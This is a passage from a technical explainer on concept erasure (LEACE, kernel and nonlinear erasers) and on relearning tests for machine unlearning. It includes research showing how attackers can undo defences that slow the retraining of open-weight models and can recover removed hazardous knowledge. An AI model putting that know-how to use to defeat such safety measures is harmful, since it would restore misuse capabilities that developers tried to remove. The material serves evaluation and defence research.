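where μ is now the mean of all the vectors. The matrix W is the inverse square root of the vectors' covariance matrix Σ. It "whitens" the vectors, meaning that it rescales and mixes their coordinates until they are uncorrelated and each has a variance of one. P projects the result onto the direction Wc, which is the only direction in the whitened space that correlates with the label. W⁺ undoes the whitening. The formula thus isolates the part of each vector that is correlated with the label and subtracts it.

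Whitening makes the smallest edit easy to find. Each original coordinate is a weighted sum of whitened coordinates, which can be rotated so that only one correlates with the label. The edit must set the weight on that coordinate to zero. Because the whitened coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the average squared change is the sum of the squared changes to the weights, so the smallest edit leaves the other weights unchanged.

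Belrose and colleagues give an example with two coordinates. The first coordinate x and the label z are independent fair coin flips, each worth 1 or −1, and the second coordinate is y = x + z. The vectors (1, 2) and (−1, 0) have label 1, and (1, 0) and (−1, −2) have label −1. The class means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the label is not guarded. The covariance matrix Σ has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), W has rows (1.34, −0.45) and (−0.45, 0.89), and c is (0, 1). For the vector (1, 2), the calculation goes as follows:

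1. Whitening turns the vector into (0.45, 1.34) and c into (−0.45, 0.89).
2. Projecting the whitened vector onto the whitened c gives (−0.45, 0.89).
3. Undoing the whitening turns this into (0, 1).
4. Subtracting it from (1, 2) leaves (1, 1).

The edit replaces each vector (x, y) with (x, x), which moves it by a distance of 1. Setting the second coordinate to zero would also equalize the means, but the average squared change would be 2 instead of 1. LEACE changes the vectors less because the first coordinate partly predicts the second. In this example, both labels end up with the same edited vectors, so no predictor of any kind could recover the label, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that in general.

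### Gender in biographies and grammar in every layer

Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to BERT's final hidden states for the biographies dataset. It removed a single dimension, and logistic regression could then predict gender no better than chance. A classifier's accuracy at predicting people's professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

The effect on fairness was less clear. Before the edit, the rate at which the classifier recognized people's professions typically differed by 19.8 percentage points between men and women in the same profession. The edit reduced this gap to 8.4 points. Refitting the classifier to the edited vectors raised its accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap again to 15.8 points. The theorem allows this because it constrains only the averages over all women and all men, not those within a profession.

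LEACE changes the vectors so little that Belrose and colleagues could apply it to every layer of a language model, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fit an eraser to the first layer's input, apply it, run the edited vectors through that layer, and fit the next eraser to the result. They have to fit the erasers in order because each edit changes the later layers' inputs.

They used this to test how much language models rely on parts of speech, fitting the erasers on about four million tokens. The table gives some of their results in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. SAL is an earlier method that also equalizes the class means but does not whiten the vectors.

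| Model | No edit | Random directions erased | LEACE | SAL | Word frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Erasing parts of speech did much more harm than erasing random directions, which did little. After scrubbing, Pythia 12B predicted text worse than a model based only on word frequencies. LEACE and SAL both remove all the linear information about parts of speech, so SAL's extra damage must come from destroying other information. Some of LEACE's damage may come from this as well. The random control doesn't rule out such side effects, because the directions that separate nouns from verbs probably encode other useful things.

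### Equal means with different spreads

Linear guardedness only requires the classes to have the same mean, so they can still differ in other ways. Suppose a representation is a single number, normally distributed with mean zero in both classes, but with a standard deviation of 1 in one class and 3 in the other. Logistic regression can do no better than a constant prediction. But if the classes are equally common, guessing the wider class whenever the number is more than 1.57 away from zero, and the narrower class otherwise, is right 74% of the time. By Fano's inequality, the number therefore contains at least 0.18 bits of information about the label.

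Even a linear rule can beat chance here. Guessing the wider class when the number is above 1.57, and the narrower class otherwise, is right 62% of the time. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers convex losses. Accuracy is not a convex loss, because it depends only on which side of the threshold a score falls. Ordinary training minimizes a convex loss, so it would not find this rule. However, the example fails the definition in *Null It Out*, which requires that no linear classifier be more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

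### New data

The guarantee is exact only for the means and covariances used to fit the eraser. Estimates from a finite sample differ slightly from the true values, so the class means will not be quite equal on new data.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* measured the difference on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs, using 85 pairs of attributes and vectors from four image models. When the researchers trained and tested a linear probe on the same photographs they had used to fit LEACE, its AUROC was exactly 0.5 every time. LEACE guarantees this result, so the result is not evidence about new data. On photographs of other people, linear probes averaged 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the image model, and neural networks averaged 0.863 to 0.903.

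The small linear leak is about what sampling error would produce. The squared difference remaining between the class means grows with the number of coordinates and shrinks with the number of examples. For 768 coordinates, two equally common classes and the roughly 93,000 photographs available for fitting, a rough calculation gives an AUROC of about 0.55 for the best linear predictor. More data would reduce this error, but more web biographies would not help a developer who fits an eraser on them and then uses it on job applications, where the class means may be different.

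### Later layers

A network's own nonlinear layers can undo linear guardedness. Many networks use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Applying ReLU to the two bell curves changes the class means from zero for both to 0.40 and 1.20, and a linear predictor can then use the difference.

Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) saw a concept return this way in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*. They applied LEACE to the output of the first block of AION-1, a model that estimates how far away galaxies are, to erase how spread out a galaxy looks. For a numerical label like this one, LEACE's guarantee covers only linear regression with squared error. After the next attention layer, a linear probe explained 90.9% of the variation in this property, compared with 91.2% without the erasure.

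A guarantee for one layer's output does not extend to later layers. Concept scrubbing addresses this by erasing the concept again at every layer, but each erasure prevents only linear predictors from recovering the concept from that layer's input. Belrose and colleagues leave open whether a network trained under such constraints would learn to encode the concept nonlinearly.

### Predictions that reveal the concept

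Developers often erase a concept and then train a linear classifier for some other task, assuming that its predictions cannot depend on the concept. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, showed that this can fail when the classifier has more than two classes. (A log-linear model is one that turns linear scores into probabilities, as logistic regression does.)

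Their construction uses vectors with two coordinates. Suppose the vectors from women's biographies lie in the upper-right and lower-left quadrants, those from men's lie in the other two, and both groups have a mean of zero. A classifier with four classes has the weights (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), one pair per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. The vector (2, 1) gets scores of 3, −1, −3 and 1, so the classifier predicts the first class, which corresponds to the upper-right quadrant. The predicted class always identifies the quadrant, and therefore the person's gender.

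Each of the four scores is a linear function of the vector, so no linear predictor can recover gender from the scores either. The leak comes from picking the highest score, which is a nonlinear step. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that whenever straight boundaries divide the space into regions that each contain only one gender, some multiclass model's predictions reveal almost the full bit of information about gender.

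They also tested this on BERT's vectors for the biographies, after guarding gender with a method similar to LEACE. Classifiers with only four to eight classes recovered gender almost perfectly, but they were trained to reveal gender, not to predict professions. A multiclass model followed by a gender classifier is in effect a small neural network, so the experiment shows that nonlinear information about gender remained, but not that an ordinary profession classifier would expose it.

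When a linear classifier has only two classes, its predictions can't reveal more about a concept than a linear rule could. Suppose it predicts "yes" for a proportion u of women and v of men, in a group with equal numbers of each. The best guess of gender from its prediction is right with probability ½ + |u − v|/2. That guess is a linear rule, because it depends only on whether one linear score is above a threshold. So if no linear rule can predict gender with more than 51% accuracy, u and v differ by at most two percentage points. Ravfogel and colleagues prove a bound of this kind, and a similar theorem about usable information for models whose predicted probabilities can take only two values.

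LEACE controls convex losses, not accuracy, so it does not provide what these results require. In the example with two bell curves, a classifier that predicts "yes" above 1.57 does so for 30% of the wider class and 6% of the narrower one, even though the label is linearly guarded.

### Leakage within a profession

A concept can also be linearly guarded across a whole dataset yet predictable within parts of it. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel and colleagues noted that gender might be guarded across all biographies but not among nurses alone. They tried to prevent this by training each round's classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen profession.

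*Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves that such leakage is unavoidable if the concept is correlated with the task and the representation remains linearly useful for the task. For example, suppose 80% of women and 20% of men in a dataset are nurses, and everyone else is a surgeon. Suppose also that a linear score of the edited vectors is still on average one point higher for nurses than for surgeons of the same gender. The difference in professions alone would make women's average score 0.6 points higher than men's. Guardedness requires the two averages to be equal, so within each profession women must score on average 0.6 points lower than men. Anyone who knows a person's profession can then use the score to help predict their gender.

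Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measured this leakage on four datasets, including the biographies of surgeons and nurses. They trained a separate linear probe for each task class, for example one for surgeons and one for nurses, and a neural network on all the data. In the table, 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Task and concept | Linear within class, original | Linear within class, after LEACE | Neural network, original | Neural network, after LEACE |
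|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or nurse; gender | 98.6 | 95.1 | 98.9 | 98.1 |
| Type of bird; background of the picture | 85.7 | 72.4 | 79.8 | 74.6 |
| Whether a tweet mentions a user; dialect | 61.8 | 38.1 | 56.0 | 55.1 |
| Whether a comment is toxic; whether it concerns gender or sexuality | 51.9 | 33.4 | 42.8 | 36.0 |

For surgeons and nurses, a score of 95.1 means that the linear probes correctly identified the gender of about 97.5% of people, averaged over men and women. Someone who knew the profession could therefore still read gender from the vectors almost perfectly after erasure with LEACE. Erasure also lowered the accuracy of predicting the profession from 96.8% to 76.6%.

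This kind of leak can pass common audits. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* considers a hospital that shares vectors computed from chest X-rays so that others can detect collapsed lungs. The hospital wants to hide whether a patient has a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Among 19,237 X-rays, 88% of those with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

After LEACE, the vectors still revealed information about tubes that the diagnosis did not. An attacker who saw the vectors and knew the diagnosis detected tubes with an AUROC of 0.771 among patients with the same diagnosis, where the diagnosis itself is no help. An auditor might miss this leak by testing only attackers who saw just the vectors, because the best of them reached 0.804, below the 0.886 that the diagnosis alone would have given. When LEACE was fitted to the same vectors that were being released, so that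 its guarantee held exactly, logistic regression still reached 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups. Sampling error in the eraser therefore cannot explain the whole leak.

The same study proposes a version of LEACE that equalizes the means within each diagnosis instead of overall. Fitting this version to the released vectors lowered those two figures to 0.502 and 0.483. It also preserved more of the vectors' usefulness in the main experiment, where a linear test for collapsed lungs had an AUROC of 0.865, compared with 0.731 after ordinary LEACE and 0.907 with the original vectors.

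However, the vectors keep whatever the diagnosis reveals about treatment, so an attacker without the diagnosis did better than before, at 0.857. The hospital has to decide which of these leaks matters, because no edit can prevent both while keeping the vectors linearly useful for diagnosis. Making the vectors completely independent of the concept would not resolve the conflict. The study proves that if such a representation is still informative about a correlated task, it must leak the concept within at least one task class. The new version also offered little protection against stronger attackers. The best attacker that knew the diagnosis still reached an AUROC of 0.767 within diagnosis groups, almost the same as with ordinary LEACE.

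## Guarantees against nonlinear recovery and their cost

To stop every possible predictor, an eraser must achieve label independence, meaning that all classes have the same distribution of vectors, not just the same mean. If a region of the space holds a larger share of women's vectors than of men's, checking whether a vector falls in that region gives a predictor some information about gender.

*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) describes conditions stronger than equal means but weaker than equal distributions. If every product of up to N coordinates has the same average in each class, then for any convex loss, no polynomial predictor of degree N does better than a constant. N = 1 requires equal means, and N = 2 also requires equal variances and covariances. The N = 2 condition is still far from guaranteeing that the representation is independent of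 the class. For example, a number that is 1 or −1 with equal probability has the same mean and variance as one drawn from a standard normal distribution, but checking whether it is exactly 1 or −1 tells them apart every time. Raising N soon becomes impractical, because vectors with 768 coordinates have about 295,000 products of two coordinates and 14.6 billion products of four.

Matching low-order averages across classes can even add information about the class. Quirke and Belrose derived an edit called QLEACE, which applies a different transformation to each class so that all classes have equal means and covariances. They edited the CIFAR-10 pictures this way and trained image classifiers on them. Two modern architectures learned slowly at first, but after about 16 passes through the data their loss fell sharply, and it ended lower than on the original pictures. The likely reason is that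 pixel values fill the same box for every class, and each class's transformation slants the box differently, so a classifier can identify the class from the slant.

### The most an eraser can keep

Even an ideal eraser has to discard something. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, adapted a limit from earlier research on privacy. Let R′ be the erased version of R. If R′ is independent of the concept label Z, then

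I(R;R′) ≤ H(R|Z).

The eraser takes only R as input, so I(R;R′) equals the information that R′ contains about R and Z together, which is I(Z;R′) + I(R;R′|Z). The first term is zero, and the second can't exceed the uncertainty about R that remains once Z is known.

The entropy of a representation R is the sum of H(R|Z) and I(R;Z), where Z is the concept to be erased. The only unavoidable loss is therefore I(R;Z), the information R carries about the concept, which is at most one bit for a binary label. An eraser that keeps more than H(R|Z) bits of information about R must leak at least the excess as information about the concept.

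Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues reach the limit under three strict conditions: the representation takes finitely many values with known probabilities, no value occurs in more than one class, and the probabilities in one class are a reordering of those in the other. The eraser then pairs each woman's vector with an equally likely man's vector and gives both the same output. If the probabilities don't match, the eraser assigns outputs partly at random so that both classes still produce the same distribution. Erasure remains perfect, but R′ keeps less information than H(R|Z). Finding the best random assignment is computationally hard, so they use a greedy approximation.

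### Nurses and surgeons

The limit concerns the total information, which may not be the information anyone wants. In the earlier example of nurses and surgeons, 80% of the women and 20% of the men were nurses. Suppose there are equal numbers of women and men, and the representation records only gender and profession. The table shows two erasers.

| Person | Share of population | Output of pairing eraser | Output of sorting eraser |
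|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 40% | A | "nurse" a quarter of the time, otherwise blank |
| Female surgeon | 10% | B | "surgeon" |
| Male nurse | 10% | B | "nurse" |
| Male surgeon | 40% | A | "surgeon" a quarter of the time, otherwise blank |

The pairing eraser outputs A for 80% of women and 80% of men, so its output is independent of gender. It keeps 0.72 of the original 1.72 bits, which is exactly the limit. But half the people with output A and half of those with output B are nurses, so the output contains no information about profession.

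The sorting eraser outputs "nurse" for 20% of each gender, "surgeon" for 20% and a blank for 60%. It also keeps 0.72 bits, but 0.4 bits of that are about profession. Someone who guesses when the output is blank will be right about profession 70% of the time.

No eraser that makes the vectors independent of gender can preserve more than 70% accuracy in predicting profession, averaged over women and men. Any classifier that uses only the erased vectors must label the same proportion q of women and of men as nurses. Since 80% of women and 20% of men are nurses, its error rate is at least |0.8 − q| for women and |q − 0.2| for men. These sum to at least 0.6, so the average error rate is at least 30%. Profession could be predicted perfectly from the original representation, so erasing gender lowers accuracy by at least 30 percentage points.

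### Why real hidden states don't fit

It is reasonable to assume a finite list of vectors for word embeddings, because a vocabulary is finite. The assumption works poorly for hidden states computed from whole texts. A developer could pair up the vectors of 399,423 biographies, but the next biography would almost certainly have a vector not on the list. Some texts also break the rule that no value occurs in both classes, because the same text, such as "Dr. Lee teaches chemistry", could describe a man or a woman.

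Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues' eraser reached the limit on artificial data from a finite set of points when the class probabilities matched. They also applied it to GloVe word vectors and to OpenAI text embeddings with 3,072 coordinates. For these, they had to estimate the distributions using kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability on every sample and adds the bumps up. Such estimates are unreliable with so many coordinates. Trained classifiers recovered less of the concept than after rival methods, but probe results don't guarantee removal. The theorem covers only an eraser built from the true distribution, and no sample can certify independence without further assumptions.

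### Kernel erasure

A more practical approach keeps linear erasure but applies it to a richer set of features. A kernel is a similarity score between two vectors that equals the dot product of two longer lists of features, one computed from each vector. For vectors with coordinates x and y, such a list might contain a constant, x, y, x², y² and xy. A linear predictor on these features can produce curved boundaries in the original space.

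In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tested whether some kernel captures everything GloVe encodes about gender. They trained an eraser to delete one direction in the kernel's feature space while training a linear adversary to predict gender from what remained. Because this produces kernel features rather than word vectors, they trained another network to produce word vectors with approximately those features.

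Before erasure, classifiers using any of the kernels predicted gender with more than 99% accuracy. Afterward, classifiers with the same kernel and settings as the eraser averaged between 49% and 75%, depending on the kernel. The protection mostly disappeared against other classifiers. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, a polynomial classifier with the same settings reached 59%, but one with different settings reached 98%. A neural network with one hidden layer reached 97% whichever kernel the eraser had used, and combining several kernels didn't help.

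Different kernels, and different settings of the same kernel, define different features, so removing gender from one set of features leaves it available in others. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, add that even within one feature space, linear erasure stops only linear predictors. Because of these limits, it is not very reassuring that kernel erasure lowered profession accuracy on BERT's vectors for the biographies only from 76.9% to 74.2%.

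### Density matching

Saillenfest and Lemberger use a kernel to compare whole distributions. Their measure, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

MMD² = average k(two women) + average k(two men) − 2 × average k(a woman and a man),

where k is the Gaussian kernel, which is close to 1 for nearby vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. If the groups are thoroughly mixed, vectors are on average as similar across groups as within them, and the MMD is zero. With a Gaussian kernel the converse also holds, so a true MMD of zero means that the distributions are identical. For the earlier example of two bell curves with equal means but different spreads, a kernel of width 1 gives an MMD² of about 0.20.

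Their method learns a projection that keeps a chosen number of dimensions, r, and minimizes the MMD between the projected groups. It worked better when they first removed the linear information with *LEACE*. The guarantee holds if the true MMD after projection is zero, which requires a subspace in which women's and men's vectors have the same distribution. Saillenfest and Lemberger also assume that all information about the concept lies in a linear subspace that the projection can delete. Training only lowers an MMD estimate computed from finite batches, so it doesn't show that either condition holds.

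Keeping fewer dimensions hides gender better but lowers profession accuracy more. Accuracy fell from 80.0% to 65.5% with 150 dimensions and to 54.1% with 50.

### A theorem about an encoder and a decoder

In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (October 2026), Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham train two networks together. The encoder turns R into a code R′ of 512 numbers, and the decoder tries to rebuild R from the code and the correct concept label. Training minimizes

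average squared reconstruction error + λ × HSIC(R′,Z).

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is another kernel measure. With suitable kernels, its true value is zero exactly when R′ and Z are independent. The decoder already receives the gender label, so the code doesn't need to contain gender, but it must contain everything else required to rebuild the vector.

The theorem assumes that an unknown function produces each vector from the concept label and a hidden variable U, which stands for everything else. U must be independent of the label, and different combinations of the two must give different vectors. If the decoder also rebuilds R perfectly and R′ is independent of Z, then I(R;R′) = H(R|Z). The code therefore keeps as much as the limit allows. The proof rests on the identity

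I(R;R′) = H(R|Z) − H(R|R′,Z),

which holds for any code that is a fixed function of R and independent of Z. Perfect reconstruction makes the last term zero.

Simai and colleagues call the result "perfect nonlinear guardedness", but the protection against nonlinear predictors comes from independence, which the theorem assumes. The theorem itself shows that no other independent code could have kept more information. They state that it describes an ideal optimum, which training may not reach.

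The ideal optimum can also be useless. In the population of nurses and surgeons, the pairing eraser satisfies every condition of the theorem, with U equal to its output, A or B. A decoder can recover the profession exactly from the output and the gender, but the output alone contains no information about profession. Simai and colleagues also change the concept by giving the decoder a different label, which here would turn a female nurse into a male surgeon. A smooth network trained on real biographies will probably find a more sensible pairing, because similar texts tend to have similar vectors, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

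Like any other edit, a network that gives each biography its own code cannot achieve exact independence, even if every probe fails on its codes.

### What trained networks achieve

The table compares results on BERT's vectors for the biographies. Always guessing the more common gender gives the correct answer about 54% of the time. KRaM, from *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2023), is an earlier method that trains a network to spread out the vectors within each class.

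| Method | Gender accuracy | Codelength for gender (thousands of bits) | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 2.7 | 80.0% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 211.8 | 51.4% |
| Density matching, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 192.2 | 65.5% |
| Density matching, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 193.5 | 54.1% |
| Encoder–decoder, λ = 5 | 54.7% | not measured | 72.3% |

The encoder–decoder loses about 8 points of profession accuracy, far less than the other methods at a similar level of gender accuracy. Simai and colleagues used a larger neural network as their probe than Saillenfest and Lemberger did, so the comparison probably doesn't understate the encoder–decoder's leakage. However, they trained each configuration five times and reported the run with the best trade-off.

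Codelength and accuracy rank KRaM and density matching differently, because KRaM has both the longer code and the higher gender accuracy. In Saillenfest and Lemberger's experiment on race in tweets, the codes after density matching took more than 300,000 bits, although the dataset has only 176,000 binary labels. As in the scrubbing experiments, codes this long partly reflect overconfident probes.

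Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, also minimizes HSIC, but it preserves useful information by maximizing other HSIC terms instead of rebuilding the vector. It brought probe accuracy close to chance, while the best earlier methods left it 8 to 14 points above chance. Simai and colleagues compared Obliviator with the encoder–decoder at a gender accuracy of about 56%. Obliviator kept 56% profession accuracy, or 61% when it could use profession labels, while the encoder–decoder kept about 74% without those labels.

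How much of this cost is inherent depends on the data. When Akbari and colleagues gave Obliviator the profession labels and applied it to vectors from DeepSeek, a larger language model, profession accuracy fell only a little. They suggest that the trade-off may reflect what a particular model has learned more than a real link between gender and profession. But some of the cost can come from the population. In another experiment, 80% of happy tweets and 20% of sad ones were in African-American English, and erasing race cost more than in balanced data. They attribute the extra cost to a biased estimate of HSIC. But with equal numbers of happy and sad tweets, these proportions match those for the nurses and surgeons, so no classifier using vectors independent of race could exceed 70% accuracy.

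Erasure can also do more damage when a developer puts the edited vectors back into a language model. Simai and colleagues trained an encoder–decoder on toxicity using the final hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B, then replaced each state with a decoded one during text generation. Perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts a text, rose from 3.4 to 2,807. Decoding with the original label did similar damage, so they attribute the rise to reconstruction errors. They got fluent text by adding only the decoder's change to the original hidden state. This steers the model but doesn't erase the concept, because the original state is still part of the sum.

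*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) illustrates how hard it is to know when nonlinear erasure is complete. The method moves vectors in directions that make a neural network probe fail, while trying to keep them in the region that natural texts occupy. The researchers retrain the probe from scratch every eight rounds to find information the old one missed, and they also test the final vectors with a trained probe.

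In one of the tweet datasets, other kinds of predictor found somewhat more information about race than Simai and colleagues' main probe did. A nearest-neighbor classifier predicted race with 57.3% accuracy against a baseline of 50.1%. The team then went further and tested directly whether the codes were independent of race. They computed HSIC on held-out tweets, shuffled the race labels 500 times, and checked whether the real value stood out from the shuffled ones. They repeated this on 20 separate samples, of which about one would fail by chance if the codes were independent of race.

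With 1,000 tweets per sample, none of the 20 samples failed in either of the two tweet datasets. With 2,000, four failed in each, and with 5,000, 13 failed in one dataset and 10 in the other. HSIC had fallen by a factor of at least 67 compared with the original BERT vectors, so the remaining dependence was weak. But the trained network had not reached the independence that the theorem assumes, and an evaluator with only 1,000 tweets would not have detected this.

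## Retraining a model to see whether knowledge returns

Concept erasure edits representations, so its guarantees don't cover facts stored in the weights. To look for those facts, evaluators often train an unlearned model a little further and measure whether the knowledge returns. This relearning test can find more than a probe can, because training can change every layer of the network, while a probe only reads the output of one. But training also adds information, so when the retrained model answers correctly, the evaluator still has to show that the answer was in the weights before the test began.

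### Savings

In 1885 the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus described an effect called savings, in which people relearn material they seem to have forgotten faster than they first learned it. Researchers who study unlearning use the same idea. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) defines relearn time as the number of passes through the forget set that an unlearned model needs to regain the original model's accuracy on it. A short relearn time suggests that the model still holds information about the data. A related score, the Anamnesis Index, is the unlearned model's relearn time divided by that of a model trained from scratch without the forget set. For this score, relearning is complete once accuracy is within a chosen margin of the original. A value near 1 means that the unlearned model had no head start.

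Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, show how much this kind of comparison adds. To simulate children adopted abroad, who stop hearing their first language and later seem to have lost it completely, they trained speech recognition models on one language for up to 8,400 steps and then switched abruptly to another. In their main example, they switched from German to French. Within 4,000 steps of the switch, accuracy at predicting the next piece of a German transcript had fallen to 25.9%, about the same as when the decoder received scrambled input instead of real audio (25.4%).

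Plantinga and colleagues then trained the models on German and counted the steps needed to reach 70% accuracy. Models with early German training needed 14.3% fewer steps than models trained only on French. Early training on any other language might have helped, even if no German remained, so the researchers added a control group trained on English and then French. The German group needed 12.8% fewer steps than the control group. If the French-only models took 1,000 steps, the German group would take about 857 and the English group about 983, so nearly all of the saving came from early training on German specifically.

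To find which layers produced the saving, the researchers exchanged groups of layers between the German–French models and the French-only models, let the parts adjust to each other, and repeated the test. Exchanging the earliest layers reduced the saving most. These layers process basic features of sound, and probes found more information about German speech sounds in the early layers of the German–French models than in those of the French-only models. The German–French models had therefore mostly retained a way of processing sound rather than German words. A saving shows that something useful remains from earlier training, but it doesn't show that the particular content an evaluator cares about remains.

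### Why step counts mislead

Without controls like these, there is no way to judge whether a step count is high or low. Deeb and Roger point out that the number of steps a model takes to regain its knowledge doesn't show whether the knowledge was hidden or the model learned it again. Plantinga and colleagues call their 70% threshold arbitrary, but this matters less in their study because every model had to reach the same threshold.

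The count also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured relearning on the WMDP biology questions in several unlearned versions of a Llama model. At the lowest learning rate, a model treated with a method called ELM relearned in 120 steps, while one treated with RMU had reached only 55.8% accuracy after 510. At a rate eight times higher, the ELM model took 30 steps and the RMU model took 33. Depending on the learning rate, an evaluator could therefore report that RMU is far more durable than ELM or that they are about equal.

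The test can also teach the model the removed information, because any model trained on the forget set for long enough will learn it, even one that never saw it before. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) measured this effect in image classifiers trained from scratch without one of ten classes. Their accuracy on the missing class rose from 0% to between 12% and 54%, depending on the class, after the paper's proposed relearning test. A similar rise in an unlearned network would therefore be weak evidence that the network had retained the class.

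Comparison with a retrained model helps, but the result is not always easy to interpret. Yong and colleagues found that unlearned image classifiers could recover the forgotten class faster than networks that had never seen it, which is good evidence that something remained. *UNO* (2025) made the comparison for image generators, using 20 examples and 50 training steps, and counted how many of the resulting pictures showed the forgotten class. Every unlearned model produced more such pictures than the retrained model when trained on celebrity photographs, but fewer when trained on handwritten digits. Because the retrained model held no information about the forgotten class, the result for digits can't mean that the unlearned models held less.

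A more likely explanation is that some unlearning methods make a network harder to train, which can happen without changing what the network computes. Suppose its output depends on the product of two weights. The pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) have the same product, so the network behaves the same with either. But at a given small learning rate, a training step moves the product about 50 times as far with the second pair, because the large weight multiplies both the small weight's update and that update's effect on the product. Depending on the learning rate, this either speeds up training or makes it overshoot, in which case training needs a much smaller learning rate.

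Rosati, Zeng and colleagues built a defence on this principle. It enlarges selected components of a weight matrix and adds a layer that cancels the change, so the outputs stay the same but ordinary training becomes very slow. They also proved that an attacker who knows enough can undo this and a broad class of similar defences, using computation that grows only in proportion to the size of the model.

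In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) measured how far the number of retraining steps can diverge from the amount of information left in a network. They trained a very small version of BERT on a task where guessing gives 50% accuracy, then scrubbed the task from it. The table shows how many steps each network needed to learn the task afterwards.

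| Network | Steps to learn the task |
|---|---|
| Never trained on the task | 75 |
| Trained on the task, then scrubbed (average of three) | 252 |
| Random weights | more than 1,000 |
| One of the scrubbed networks | 280 |
| The same scrubbed network, rescaled without changing its outputs | 25 |

The scrubbed networks took more than three times as long to retrain as the network that had never learned the task, even though scrubbing can't leave a network with less than no knowledge of the task. The network with random weights took longest because it also lacked the general knowledge of language that makes new tasks easy to learn. The networks in the last two rows have identical outputs and contain identical information, yet one needed 11 times as many steps as the other.

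Relearning speed can also miss a fact completely, as an example from the same paper shows. Suppose a single weight stores a fact whose value is either 1 or −1, and later training on other data shrinks the weight towards zero. For example, suppose each retraining step closes 10% of the gap between the weight and the correct value, and the test ends when the gap is below 0.1. If the correct value is 1, a weight that starts at 0.5 takes 16 steps and a weight that starts at 0 takes 22. A weight that starts at 0.001 also takes 22, so the test can't distinguish it from one that never stored the fact. But its sign still gives the correct value with certainty, so the weight retains the full bit of information.

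The paper also proves a converse. A model can learn the task in one step even if it is independent of the harmful training data and its representation contains no information about the label. This happens when the input already has a feature that matches the label and the model only has to start using it.

Developers can also train a model to relearn slowly. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) makes this delay the goal of unlearning, so the delay becomes weaker as independent evidence of removal, just as a probe's failure is weaker evidence when the encoder was trained to defeat it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) suppressed medical knowledge throughout pretraining by regularly training the model to do worse on medical documents. At one billion parameters, their model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to match an ordinary model's medical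 performance, while a model trained with most medical documents filtered out needed 0.10 million. The suppressed model is unlikely to hold much less medical information than the filtered one, and its weights depend on documents that the filtered model never saw.

Relearning speed is still useful to a developer who wants to know how much work it would take to misuse a released model, whether that work is due to missing information or slow training. The result applies only to the kinds of retraining the developer tried, and the rescaled BERT network shows how much an easy change can alter it.

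### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger designed a test to distinguish recovering information that a model still holds from teaching it again. They start with facts that the original model can answer questions about and that are independent, so knowing some doesn't help anyone guess the rest. A developer applies an unlearning method to all of them. The evaluator then splits the facts at random into two groups, T and V, trains the unlearned model on T, and measures its accuracy on V. Because T contains no clues to V, correct answers on V must come from information that remained in the weights after unlearning.

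The test works if the unlearning method hides all the facts in a similar way. Training on T then teaches the model to stop hiding the facts in T, and this change carries over to V. An evaluator can retrain the model for much longer than in an ordinary relearning test, because extra training on T can't reveal the answers in V.

Psychologists had seen the same pattern in people. In an experiment described in *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours*, participants learned the positions of letters on an unusual keyboard, forgot some, and then relearned a portion. Their memory for the other letters also improved. Harvey and Stone (1996), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, showed that training a neural network on new, unrelated associations can usually improve its imperfect recall of old ones. *Free-Lunch Learning* proved that such recovery follows from spreading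 each association over many weights. Relearning some associations pulls all the weights back towards their earlier values, which helps the others too. Something similar may happen after unlearning. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that, in small networks, unrelated training moved the weights back along the path that erasure took.

Deeb and Roger used four datasets, mainly with Llama 3, a model with eight billion parameters.

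| Dataset | Facts | Where the model learned them |
|---|---|---|
| Years | The years of major events in the 20th century | Pretraining |
| MMLU | Exam questions, grouped so that the groups share little information | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | 785 questions on biosecurity and cybersecurity, left after strict removal of similar questions | Pretraining |
| Random Birthdays | Randomly chosen birth years of people with randomly generated names | Fine-tuning by the researchers |

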